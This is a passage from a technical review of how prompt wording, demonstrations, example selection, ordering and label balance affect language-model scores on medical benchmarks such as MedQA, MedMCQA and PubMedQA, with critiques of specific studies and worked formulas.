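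On NCBI Disease, one demonstration raised the number of disease mentions that LLaMA 2 marked correctly from 148 to 449, out of 960. The demonstration may have clarified the format, what to mark, or both, and the counts don't show which. Adding a demonstration didn't change the error counts of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 gave no off-task or misformatted replies on HoC or ChemProt, and only a few empty ones on MedQA, so these failures occur mainly in weaker models and models without instruction tuning.

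Meditron-7B is an extreme case of the latter. Its developers trained a LLaMA 2 model further on medical papers and clinical guidelines but did not instruction-tune it. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested it on 200 questions from each of three test sets, with each question in five wordings. On PubMedQA, 99% of the replies contained no "yes", "no" or "maybe". On MedQA, the model got 4.0% right with the original wording and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four.

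We can learn almost nothing about a model's medical knowledge from a score of 4% on a four-option test, because random guessing would score about 25%. The higher scores aren't much evidence of knowledge either. Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions are separate requirements, which seems right, but the test was harsh. It stopped every reply after 10 tokens, so a reply that began by restating the question would have ended before it reached an answer.

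The same limit may have hurt models that do follow instructions. Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, got 48.0% on MedQA with the bare question and 26.5% when the prompt told it to respond as a practising physician. Across the five wordings, 10.5% of its replies were unreadable. If most of those came from the physician prompt, about half of the replies to that prompt were unreadable.

### MedGemma with five prompts

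A more direct test of the claim keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, did this with MedGemma, an open medical model from Google with versions of 4 billion and 27 billion weights. They ran the smaller version on all 4,183 MedMCQA questions with each of five prompts. The model generated the most probable token at each step, up to 256 tokens. A program then searched the reply for an answer letter and marked the question wrong if it found none.

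The last row of the table is for option-probability scoring, where the model writes nothing.

| Method | Accuracy | Position bias, as published | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, reply with the letter | 47.6% | 0.137 | 45.9% |
| Zero-shot, chain of thought | 41.9% | 0.275 | 52.3% |
| Three demonstrations | 35.7% | 0.472 | 76.0% |
| Three demonstrations, chain of thought | 40.8% | 0.413 | 68.4% |
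| Question and options only | 43.0% | 0.096 | 41.2% |
| Option-probability scoring | 51.8% | 0.013 | not given |

Position bias is meant to measure how far the distribution of the model's answer letters departs from that of the correct answers. It is the average, over the four letters, of the absolute difference between the share of the model's answers that used a letter and the share of questions for which that letter is correct. The published values don't match this definition. Calculated from the published letter shares, the bias is 0.069 for the plain zero-shot prompt and 0.219 with three demonstrations. The demonstrations roughly tripled the bias in both the published and the recalculated values.

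A is the correct answer to 32.2% of the questions, but with three demonstrations the model chose it for 76.0%. Its accuracy was 35.7%, barely above the 32.2% it would have got by always answering A. The same weights scored 47.6% without demonstrations, so the model's medical knowledge can't have disappeared, and 35.7% doesn't measure that knowledge. There is no particular reason to think 47.6% measures it either, except that it is the higher score.

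It is harder to say why the demonstrations hurt performance so much. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe them as curated in the main text but as randomly sampled from different medical subjects in the appendix. They don't print the three questions or say which letters were correct. They also list prompts with randomly chosen demonstrations, with demonstrations balanced across the four letters, with demonstrations from the test question's own subject, and with the curated ones in two other orders, but they report no results for any of these. Results for the balanced set would have been the most useful, because they could have shown whether the model was copying a letter from the examples.

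Larger models seem less easily swayed by biased demonstrations. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with three demonstrations designed to favour option B. When B was the wrong answer, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Gemini's accuracy shifted by up to 10 percentage points, but in the opposite direction from what following the cue would produce.

The chain-of-thought result has a different problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the 5.7-point loss to the model reasoning its way out of correct answers. In one case they print, a baby has a white patch in the mouth and the right answer is D, candidiasis. The model's reply starts with "A) Tuberculosis", calls it rare in children, and moves on to option B before reaching the 256-token limit, and the study records the answer as A.

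The program took the first valid letter in each reply. If it worked as described, any reply that went through the options in order would count as A, whatever the model was going to conclude. Two other printed failures, on acute gout and on the longest cranial nerve, also discuss option A first and are counted as A. The low rate of unreadable replies (2.1% with chain of thought, 1.4% without) doesn't rule out this error, because a reply cut off after "A)" still counts as readable. Some of the loss may well be real, but the published figures don't show how much.

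The scores of 47.6% and 41.9% also don't quite match a breakdown of the same 4,183 questions. It lists 1,511 that the model got right with both zero-shot prompts, 750 that it got right only without chain of thought, and 512 that it got right only with it. Those counts give 54.1% without chain of thought and 48.4% with it, though the gap is still 5.7 points.

Chain of thought does not hurt every small model. *Small Model Syndrome* tested several prompts on MedQA with the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a zero-shot prompt with chain of thought scored highest, at 64.03%. Adding examples lowered the score, as it did for MedGemma.

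### The same models in Google's hands

Google's own scores for what appear to be the same MedGemma models are higher throughout. For MedMCQA, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 55.7% for the version with 4 billion weights and 70.2% for the larger one. On PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the abstract, the difference is enormous:

| PubMedQA accuracy | 4 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
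|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan, full abstract | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| Google | 73.4% | 77.2% |

Always answering "yes" would score about 55%, which is higher than both of the lower scores, so they can't be a sensible estimate of how well the models understand research papers. Google's team adjusted its prompts by hand on training and validation questions, and notes that prompt changes sometimes had a significant effect. Differences in prompts may explain part of the gap, but a 39-point difference for one model suggests that something else was wrong too.

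One of the PubMedQA results may show a model doing a different task from the one being scored. The smaller MedGemma got 34.5% when given only the question, but 13.8% when also given the first half of the abstract. The first half of an abstract usually stops before the findings, so "maybe" would be a sensible answer, but few of the official answers are "maybe". This explanation is a guess, since Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report which answers the model gave. In their discussion, they treat this condition as removing the start of the abstract, and they advise cutting texts from the end. But their methods and results define the condition as keeping the start, so the drop came from the kind of cut they recommend.

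### Reading probabilities instead of replies

Option-probability scoring looks like a way round the format problem. The program takes the model's raw scores ℓ for the option letters at the answer slot and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(ℓ_D))

It does the same for B, C and D. No reply can be misformatted, because there is no reply.

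With this method, the smaller MedGemma scored 51.8% on MedMCQA, 4.2 points above its best written score. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that many of its apparent errors came from output formatting and that the model has more medical knowledge than its written answers show. Unreadable replies can account for at most 1.4 of those points. In the other cases, the program found a letter in the written reply, but it was not the most probable one.

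If the model always writes its most probable token, the two methods can give different answers only if the reply starts with something other than an option letter and reaches a letter later, or if the two prompts aren't quite identical. When the answers differ, it isn't obvious which better reflects the model's knowledge.

The larger MedGemma scored 64.5% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions when its answers were taken from option probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare this with the same model's 38.2% for written answers and infer that it fails to express most of what it has learned. But the 38.2% is from PubMedQA, and they give no written score for this model on MedMCQA. Google's 70.2%, apparently from written answers, is evidence against their inference.

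Option probabilities don't always give the higher score. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare several models, and MedGemma 1.5, the newer version with 4 billion weights, got 54.0% on four-option MedQA. Google reports 69.1% for the same model. Lee and colleagues ran a compressed copy, which may have lowered its score. A likelier reason for the gap is that the method leaves no room for working through a case, which many MedQA questions require. On those questions, the method measures what the model can produce in a single step.

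The method is also sensitive to the prompt's format. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tried three prompt endings with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured how much of the next-token probability fell on the option letters. All of it did with the best ending, 89% with a stray space after the answer cue, and 26% with a third ending. With that third ending, the model would usually have written something other than an option letter, and the program would have compared the options using only the remaining 26%. Mariya chose the ending by this measure rather than by accuracy, which avoids tuning the prompt on the score.

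Jais, a model built for Arabic, often put its probability on Arabic option letters. Counting only the Latin letters changed its chosen option for 35.4% of 4,927 Arabic exam questions, but accuracy fell only from 30.8% to 29.7%. Guessing would give 24%. So many answers could change with little effect on the score because few of them were based on knowledge.

The probabilities give some indication of which answers are more likely to be right. Qwen got 43.9% of all MedMCQA questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth with the largest probability gap between its first and second choices. However, the raw probabilities are far too high. Qwen gave its chosen answer a probability above 99% on over two thirds of the English questions, and about two thirds of those answers were right.

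### Points without the knowledge

A zero-shot score can also include points that took no medical knowledge. Always answering A gets 32.2% on MedMCQA, well above the 25% usually quoted as chance. In some other exam collections, the correct answer always has the same letter. The *EuropeMedQA Study Protocol* (2026), a plan for a test set of European medical exams, therefore moves the correct answer to a random position before any zero-shot test.

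Hints in the options are harder to remove. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Balepur and colleagues showed models the answer options without the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 percentage points. Memorised questions couldn't explain all of this. The models also compared the options with each other and could sometimes work out the question.

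Reordering the options is a reasonable way to check whether a model chooses answers by position or content, but the results for MedGemma conflict. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% after a random shuffle and to 20.2% when every option moved by one place. In another, Sadanandan and Behzadan found an average accuracy of 45.1% on 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders. Scores as low as those in the first experiment would be expected if the program had moved the options without updating the answer key, although the study doesn't establish that this happened. If the second experiment is the sound one, position affects MedGemma's answers, but far less than suggested by the headline finding that reordering changes 59.1% of them.

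### Questions the model has already seen

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA have been public for years, and the web text used in training may include their questions and answers. Google states that it kept its test questions out of MedGemma's training, but this doesn't cover the training of Gemma 3, the general model MedGemma is built on. Google may well have also trained MedGemma on other questions from the same exams, since the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* marks only one of its medical exam sets, MedXpertQA, as unlike any data used in development. Testing a model trained this way would still count as zero-shot.

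A cleaner check is to use an exam that didn't exist when the model's training data ended. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on Japan's national medical licensing exam from February 2024, which was held after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. They removed questions with images or several correct answers and kept the remaining 275, each with five options, in Japanese. The usual pass mark is around 80%.

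| Model and prompt | Japanese exam, 2024 | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five-shot | 87.3% | 81.4% |

If o1-preview had got most of its MedQA points by remembering the questions, it should have done much worse on the new exam, but it missed only about five of the 275 questions. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation. Nori and colleagues claim only that the model's performance is "not merely" due to memorisation.

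Equal scores don't rule out a smaller amount of inflation on MedQA, because the two exams may differ in difficulty. Licensing exams also test the same facts year after year, so training text up to 2023 could have included questions very similar to many of those from 2024.

When a model recalls a plain fact from a question in its training data, that counts as knowledge if the model can still use the fact when the question changes. A model that learned from an exam question that vitamin K reverses warfarin knows it as well as one that learned it from a textbook, provided it can still answer when the options are reordered or when asked which drug vitamin K counteracts. If it only produces "D" after that exact wording, it has memorized the answer to a test item without learning the fact.

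Patient cases are different because they test whether the model can get from symptoms to a diagnosis, and a model that remembers the answer skips that step. Even when the recalled fact is genuine knowledge, performance on questions the model has seen is a poor guide to performance on unseen ones, which is what most people who look at a score want to know.

Errors in the answer key also let a model raise its score through recall, because a model that has memorised a wrong official answer gets the point, while one that gives the medically correct answer does not. Nori and colleagues suggest that o1-preview's 96.0% on MedQA may already be at the limit set by flaws in the questions. They cite an analysis by Google researchers which found that a small but notable share of the questions have wrong labels, missing information or ambiguous wording.

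## How a few-shot prompt is built and its examples chosen

Three demonstrations cost MedGemma about 12 points in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test, and it is hard to say why without seeing which three questions they used. A few-shot prompt involves more choices than a zero-shot one, and most of them can move the score. The usual steps are:

1. Collect a pool of labelled items, normally the training part of the test set.
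2. Decide how many demonstrations to show.
3. Choose them by some rule, either once for the whole test or afresh for each test item.
4. Put them in order.
5. Write each one in the same layout as the test item, with the correct answer in the answer slot.
6. Check that the whole prompt fits in the model's context window (the most tokens it can process at once).

### The pool and the number of demonstrations

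Pools of candidate examples vary widely in size. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a study of harmful content about suicide, medical experts built a pool of 50 by picking 10 representative items for each of five categories. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, a study of CT scans of the lung arteries, had a pool of 11,399 reports. Prompts built from either pool could contain the same number of examples, because "five-shot" refers only to how many the model sees, not to how much labelling was done beforehand.

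Studies also use "shot" inconsistently. The number before it usually refers to all the demonstrations in a prompt, but in the suicide study "five-shot" meant five per category, or 25 in total.

More demonstrations don't reliably help. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 119 questions about whether reports of clinical trials include the details they should. One-shot prompts raised F1 slightly, from 0.822 to 0.830 at best, but performance got worse with three or five shots. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with 2 to 12 demonstrations, on detecting cognitive impairment from transcripts of people describing a picture. The larger models gained little beyond six demonstrations.

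Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILE*, found something similar with questions about medical images. Two examples clearly helped the five models they examined closely, but scores on problems with more examples were often below the zero-shot level. Each problem came with its own number of examples (from 2 to 19), so the problems with more examples may have been harder, which weakens the evidence that extra examples lower scores.

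### Rules for choosing

| Rule | Which demonstrations go in the prompt | Do they change with the test item? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | one set, chosen in advance | no |
| Random | a random draw from the pool | only with a new draw for each item |
| Label-balanced | equal numbers for each label | depends on the rule used within each label |
| Subject-matched | items from the same subject, such as anatomy | when the subject changes |
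| Nearest-neighbour | the pool items most similar to the test item | yes |

These rules can overlap. MMLU's five development questions per subject are both matched to the subject and fixed within it. Taherinezhad and colleagues combined label balance with similarity. For a prompt with N demonstrations, they took the N/2 most similar transcripts from impaired speakers and the N/2 most similar from healthy speakers.

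Fixed demonstrations are the simplest to check and to publish. *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, a study of aged-care records, used examples picked by hand to represent different clinical scenarios and kept them for every experiment. But one set has to serve every test item, including items it doesn't resemble. Random selection removes the researcher's judgement, but any single draw can raise or lower scores by chance, so a careful study averages over several draws.

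Examples can be matched to a question by medical specialty, so that a cardiology question gets a cardiology example. Rieff and colleagues tested something close to this. They added one unrelated example to each problem's expert-written examples, taking it either from anywhere in their test set or from the same specialty. The average score of nine models fell from 24.9% to 22.7% with the random example and to 22.6% with the same-specialty one. Each model's score had a standard error of about four points, and a few models improved, so I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the drop.

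 The shared specialty brought no visible benefit, though, presumably because an example from the right specialty can still demonstrate the wrong task.

### Measuring similarity

Nearest-neighbour selection needs a number for how alike two texts are. One way to get it is with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

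cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the test item has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the pool contains three items. All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of products:

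| Pool item | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

A two-shot prompt would use the first two items with their correct answers. The choice of examples does not depend on the test item's answer.

Some researchers use the straight-line distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so both measures give the same ranking. The distances in this example are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89.

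TF-IDF, an older method, compares words instead of meanings. It gives each word in a text the weight

tf × log(N/n)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the pool, and n is the number of those texts that contain the word. In a pool of 200 abstracts, a word that appears in 150 of them, such as "patients", has a log factor of 0.29. A drug name that appears in only two has a factor of 4.61. Two abstracts that share the drug name will therefore come out as much more alike than two that share "patients". The weights form a vector with one entry per word, and the cosine formula works as before.

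TF-IDF is fast and needs no neural network, but it can't match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" because the two phrases have no words in common. An embedding model probably can, but it may also rate two texts about different inherited diseases as similar when the task depends on the exact name.

### Five random questions from the exam itself

In an early test of GPT-4, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) used the simplest form of random selection. Their template for both zero-shot and five-shot prompts had a slot for examples between the header and the test question. They left the slot blank for zero-shot prompts. For five-shot prompts, they filled it with five questions drawn at random from the rest of the test set, with a new draw for each test question.

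They used official practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), in two sets:

| Accuracy | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, five-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, 2,173 questions | 49.10% | 53.61% | 83.76% | 86.65% |
| Sample exam, 376 questions | 56.91% | 58.78% | 84.31% | 86.70% |

Nori and colleagues' tables list 86.65% and 86.7% as GPT-4's five-shot averages, with zero-shot averages two to three points lower. Their introduction presents the five-shot figures as zero-shot, so quoting it overstates how well GPT-4 did without examples.

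The researchers raised the scores of the option-letter tokens so much that the model could in practice produce nothing else, so the gain from demonstrations can't be due to fewer unreadable replies. Demonstrations modestly improved which letter the model chose. On the sample exam, the 2.4-point gain amounts to nine questions.

Taking demonstrations from the test set breaks the usual separation between training and test data. Five questions drawn at random from more than 2,000 would rarely include a close copy of the test question, so the effect on these scores was probably small. Nearest-neighbour selection from the same set would be much riskier, because it picks the questions most similar to the test question.

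These results are now history, since later models such as o1-preview pass such exams easily without demonstrations.

### Retrieved examples for finding names in text

*Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (Ge, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of selection methods on medical text. The task was to mark entities, such as diseases, in five datasets, and the measure was strict F1. BC5CDR, NCBI Disease and MedMentions all use research papers, but MedMentions marks a much wider range of biomedical concepts. MIMIC-III consists of intensive care notes, with 12 types of entity. Reddit-Impacts consists of posts from opioid forums, where annotators marked the effects of drug use on people's health and lives.

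The team first built a structured prompt with six parts. The basic part described the task, defined the entity types and set the output format. The others were:

- a description of the dataset
- the six most frequent words for each entity type in the training data
- background from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical terms
- a general summary of errors the model had made on training items
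- randomly chosen demonstrations, five per label

The full table is in the preprint *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025). The scores below are GPT-4's F1 scores, in percent. Each middle row adds one part to the basic prompt, and the last column is the plain average of the five scores.

| Prompt | Reddit-Impacts | BC5CDR | MIMIC-III | NCBI Disease | MedMentions | Average |
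|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.2 | 69.4 | 56.6 | 33.6 | 13.8 | 38.7 |
| + dataset description | 23.5 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 41.0 |
| + frequent words | 24.6 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 38.0 | 19.5 | 43.0 |
| + UMLS background | 20.5 | 69.9 | 55.1 | 30.9 | 14.5 | 38.2 |
| + error summary | 23.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 | 37.8 | 18.3 | 42.8 |
| + demonstrations | 26.0 | 76.7 | 62.9 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
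| All parts | 27.6 | 78.0 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 37.5 | 50.7 |

Demonstrations added about 10 points on average, more than twice as much as any other part. They also helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 the most, though by a smaller margin. With demonstrations included, the other parts together added only about two points for GPT-4. The examples must have contained much of the same information as the written parts.

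Adding background from UMLS didn't improve results on average, and it made them worse on NCBI Disease and MIMIC-III. GPT-4 presumably lacked the annotators' conventions, which UMLS, a database of medical terms, doesn't contain.

Ge and colleagues then replaced the random demonstrations with retrieved ones and compared four retrieval methods. Besides TF-IDF, they used SBERT, which gives each text one embedding, and ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token and matches texts token by token. The fourth method, DPR, uses one network for the query and another for the stored texts. The table shows the average gain in F1 points over random demonstrations across the five datasets and three models (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI).

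| Retrieval method | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| SBERT | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| ColBERT | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| DPR | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

TF-IDF, the oldest and simplest method, did at least as well as the neural ones, probably because an abstract that shares rare words with the test item often contains the same disease name, already marked the way the annotators wanted. GPT-4's results fit this explanation. With five demonstrations chosen by TF-IDF, its F1 on NCBI Disease rose from 46.9 to 60.1. On Reddit-Impacts, where people describe similar experiences in very different words, TF-IDF raised F1 only from 27.6 to 28.5, while SBERT raised it to 33.7.

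The preprint lists the same precision, recall and F1 for GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 on BC5CDR when DPR is used with 10 demonstrations. This looks like a copying error, so one figure in the table may be slightly too high.

The advantage of retrieval shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because 20 random examples already cover many kinds of cases. GPT-4's mean F1 rose by 2.5 points from 5 to 10 demonstrations and by another 1.6 from 10 to 20, while LLaMA 3's fell by 1.5 points from 10 to 20.

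### How large the pool has to be

Retrieval can only find a similar example if the pool contains one. Ge and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 3 by limiting the pool to 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and averaging the results for TF-IDF and SBERT. With five demonstrations on BC5CDR, F1 was 73.3 for random demonstrations, 75.1 for retrieval from a pool of 50, 78.5 from a pool of 200, and about 80.3 from the whole training set. So a pool of 50 gave roughly a quarter of the whole training set's gain over random demonstrations, and a pool of 200 gave roughly three quarters.

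On MIMIC-III, the pool of 200 did better than the whole training set (71.5 against about 69.1). The team concludes that 100 examples are generally enough to match the whole set, since the differences fall within the confidence intervals. That conclusion seems a little generous for BC5CDR, but someone with a new kind of entity to extract can still get much of the benefit by labelling one or two hundred examples instead of thousands.

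### When the nearest examples are not the best

Nearest-neighbour selection has a more mixed record in other studies. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, Xi, Deng and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o extract rare diseases, other diseases, signs and symptoms from descriptions of rare disorders. They tried 1 to 16 demonstrations, drawn from a pool of 729 documents. They selected these at random, by nearest neighbour, or by grouping the test documents into clusters and choosing one set of demonstrations for each cluster.

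| Entity type | Best zero-shot F1 | Best few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 |
| Other disease | 0.314 | 0.518 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.478 |
| Symptom | 0.230 | 0.223 |

Nearest neighbours worked best for both kinds of disease, and random examples barely helped with the second kind. For signs, the cluster method worked slightly better, but it needs a whole batch of test documents before it can choose examples.

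No selection method helped with symptoms. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because the symptom labels are ambiguous. Another possible reason is that the training set has only 319 symptom mentions, so the documents most similar to a test document may contain none. The few-shot scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best test-set result from many combinations of selection method and number of examples. The zero-shot scores are the best of only three prompts.

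Taherinezhad and colleagues found a different winner. They compared the most similar transcripts, the least similar, a random draw, and "prototypes", always with equal numbers from impaired and healthy speakers. To find prototypes, they averaged the embeddings of all the training transcripts in a class and took the transcripts closest to that average:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ E(sᵢ)

where E(sᵢ) is the embedding of transcript i and n is the number of transcripts in the class. Since c doesn't depend on the test item, this amounts to fixed demonstrations chosen by a formula.

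Prototypes gave the best test score for five of the nine models, including GPT-4o (F1 of 0.81). The most similar transcripts were best for three, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (also 0.81). Everyone in the study described the same picture, so similarity between transcripts may have had little to do with the speakers' health. But the test set had only 71 people, and the most similar transcripts generally did best on a second dataset with several speaking tasks.

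The choice of examples hardly affected GPT-5's performance. Jiang and colleagues got an F1 of 0.828 with one random example per answer option, and 0.826 or 0.830 with similar examples, depending on the embedding model. The confidence intervals are several times wider than these differences. Better evidence helped much more. F1 rose from 0.822 to 0.893 when GPT-5 was given passages that experts had marked as relevant instead of automatically retrieved ones.

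Retrieving similar reports as examples may help with writing tasks because they show how a hospital words its conclusions. In the CT study, retrieved examples scored higher than fixed ones, and fixed ones scored higher than zero-shot prompts, on every measure of overlap with the radiologist's text, though these measures reward matching phrases. The 11,998 reports came from 10,681 patients, so the most similar report could be another one on the same patient unless the split kept each patient's reports together.

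### The order of the demonstrations

Five demonstrations can go in 120 different orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured how much the order matters compared with the choice of examples. For each task, they drew 10 sets of demonstrations and put each set in 10 orders. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in order j, then

order sensitivity = average over i of std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀)

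selection sensitivity = average over j of std(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ)

where std is the standard deviation. The first holds the examples still and varies their order, and the second does the reverse.

Across all tasks and models, order sensitivity averaged 2.0 percentage points and selection sensitivity 2.3. On MMLU, which includes medical subjects, the figures were 1.7 and 2.1. Two runs with the same examples in different random orders would typically differ by about two points, close to GPT-4's whole gain from five demonstrations on the USMLE questions. That gain is more reliable than a gain from one fixed prompt would be, because drawing new examples for each question averages out the effect of any particular order.

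Most of the models were small. For GPT-5 nano, the newest, the order of the examples mattered slightly more than their selection (2.3 points against 2.0). Three other models in Li and colleagues' table have larger order effects, so GPT-5 nano is unusual only in the ratio of the two effects, although they describe it as the model most sensitive to order.

Researchers can search for a good order by trying several on a development set, and about 250 labelled items were enough. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another, so each task needs its own search and labelled items.

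Some medical evidence suggests that the choice of examples affects how much their order matters. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a selection method that favours varied examples, using three examples in all six possible orders. On ChemProt and a set of health-advice texts, the method had the highest median score and the smallest spread.

The order of demonstrations can matter more as their number grows. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), the spread in results across five random orders stayed low on tasks that needed no reasoning. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included written reasoning, the spread grew with the number of demonstrations.

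One order effect is recency bias, a preference for the answer given in the last examples. Rieff and colleagues took 69 image problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the test question. Models scored up to 71 points higher when such an example came last, and up to 47 points lower when it came first. The team describes this as a benefit of putting the most relevant example last, but a model that simply repeated the last answer would show the same pattern, and it would be wrong whenever that answer didn't fit. Someone building a prompt doesn't know the test question's answer, so they can't choose a matching example to put last.

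### The balance of labels

Majority-label bias is a model's preference for the most common label among the demonstrations. *BiasICL* (2025) measured it with medical images by keeping the number of demonstrations constant and changing how many were positive. As the share of positive examples rose, models diagnosed more skin lesions as malignant and more chest X-rays as showing a collapsed lung, and the relationship was mostly close to linear.

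*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study in which a small LLaMA model judged answers to questions about videos, describes the bias as a shift in the model's prior preference for a label. A simple way to write this is

log(p/(1 − p)) = s(x) + b

where p is the probability of "yes", s(x) is what the test item itself contributes, and b is the push from the demonstrations. Suppose b goes from 0 to 1. An item with a 40% probability of "yes" moves to about 64%, and the answer flips. An item at 5% moves only to about 12%, and the answer stays "no". In this model, an unbalanced prompt does most of its damage on doubtful cases, which are often the ones where a second opinion would be most useful.

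Label-balanced selection is the usual remedy, and it works well when the labels are about equally common, as they were among Taherinezhad and colleagues' speakers. It is less clearly right for a rare condition, because the model may predict the condition too often if, for example, 2% of patients have it but half the demonstrations are positive. But matching the 2% rate would take 50 demonstrations to include one positive case.

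With nearest-neighbour selection, the balance of labels in the prompt varies from one test item to the next. If all five neighbours of an abstract have the same label, the prompt pushes the model towards that label. This often helps, because similar items tend to share labels, but it can mislead the model on an unusual item.

Changing the demonstrations from question to question also makes the model's bias toward certain labels harder to correct. With fixed demonstrations, a researcher can estimate this bias once and adjust the label probabilities for it. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias has to be estimated again whenever the demonstrations change.

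### Layout and length

The format of the demonstrations can affect how well the model performs. Ge and colleagues compared two layouts. In the first, the input was an ordinary sentence and the output was a list of its words, each with a label. In the second, the input was already split into the same list of words. Starting from the basic prompt, GPT-4's average F1 was 44.8 with the first layout and 48.6 with the second. With the second layout, the model doesn't have to work out how the annotators divided the text to match each label to the right word.

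A prompt for a chat model can present each demonstration as an earlier exchange, with the question as the user's message and the correct answer as the model's reply. Nori and colleagues adapted their template for GPT-4 in roughly this way.

Length sets the final limit. The task definition, the demonstrations, the test item and the answer all have to fit in the context window:

L(definition) + k × L(demonstration) + L(item) + L(answer) ≤ context window

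where k is the number of demonstrations and L is a length in tokens. If an abstract with its labels takes 350 tokens, 20 demonstrations take 7,000, which is no problem for a current model. With full articles of 5,000 tokens each, 20 demonstrations take 100,000.

The cost grows in the same way, because the model processes the demonstrations again with every test item. At the April 2025 price that Xi and colleagues used, $5 per million input tokens, 20 of those abstracts would add $35 to a run of 1,000 test items, and 20 of the articles would add $500.

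## What a model takes from the examples

People often say that demonstrations teach a model a mapping from inputs to outputs, much as training data would. They can do that, but they can also help in simpler ways. Take the earlier task of deciding whether a patient is taking a drug, with the labels "active", "discontinued" and "neither". A few solved notes in the prompt could convey:

- the answer format (one lower-case word after "Label:")
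- the set of labels (these three words and no others)
- which known task is meant (working out from a note what a patient takes)
- a new mapping, such as the convention that a drug listed only as an allergy counts as "neither"

A higher score doesn't show which of these the model was missing. For example, one demonstration fixed most of LLaMA 2's unusable replies on HoC, but the model may not have learned anything new about how abstracts relate to the hallmarks of cancer. To test whether models use the link between each input and its label, researchers break the link and measure how much the score drops.

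### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a task from the demonstrations and then doing it with what the model learned in training. Suppose the prompt contains demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and the test item is x. If only task recognition is at work, then

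p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)} ; θ) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ} ; θ)

On the left, the model is given each input with its label, while on the right it is given the same inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference, and shuffling the labels among the demonstrations wouldn't change the answer.

Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to labels that the model did not have from training. The model needs the input-label pairs to do this, so its answers must differ when the labels are shuffled. A difference doesn't prove task learning, though, because a model that merely repeats the label of the last demonstration would also change its answer after a shuffle.

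### The dispute over random labels

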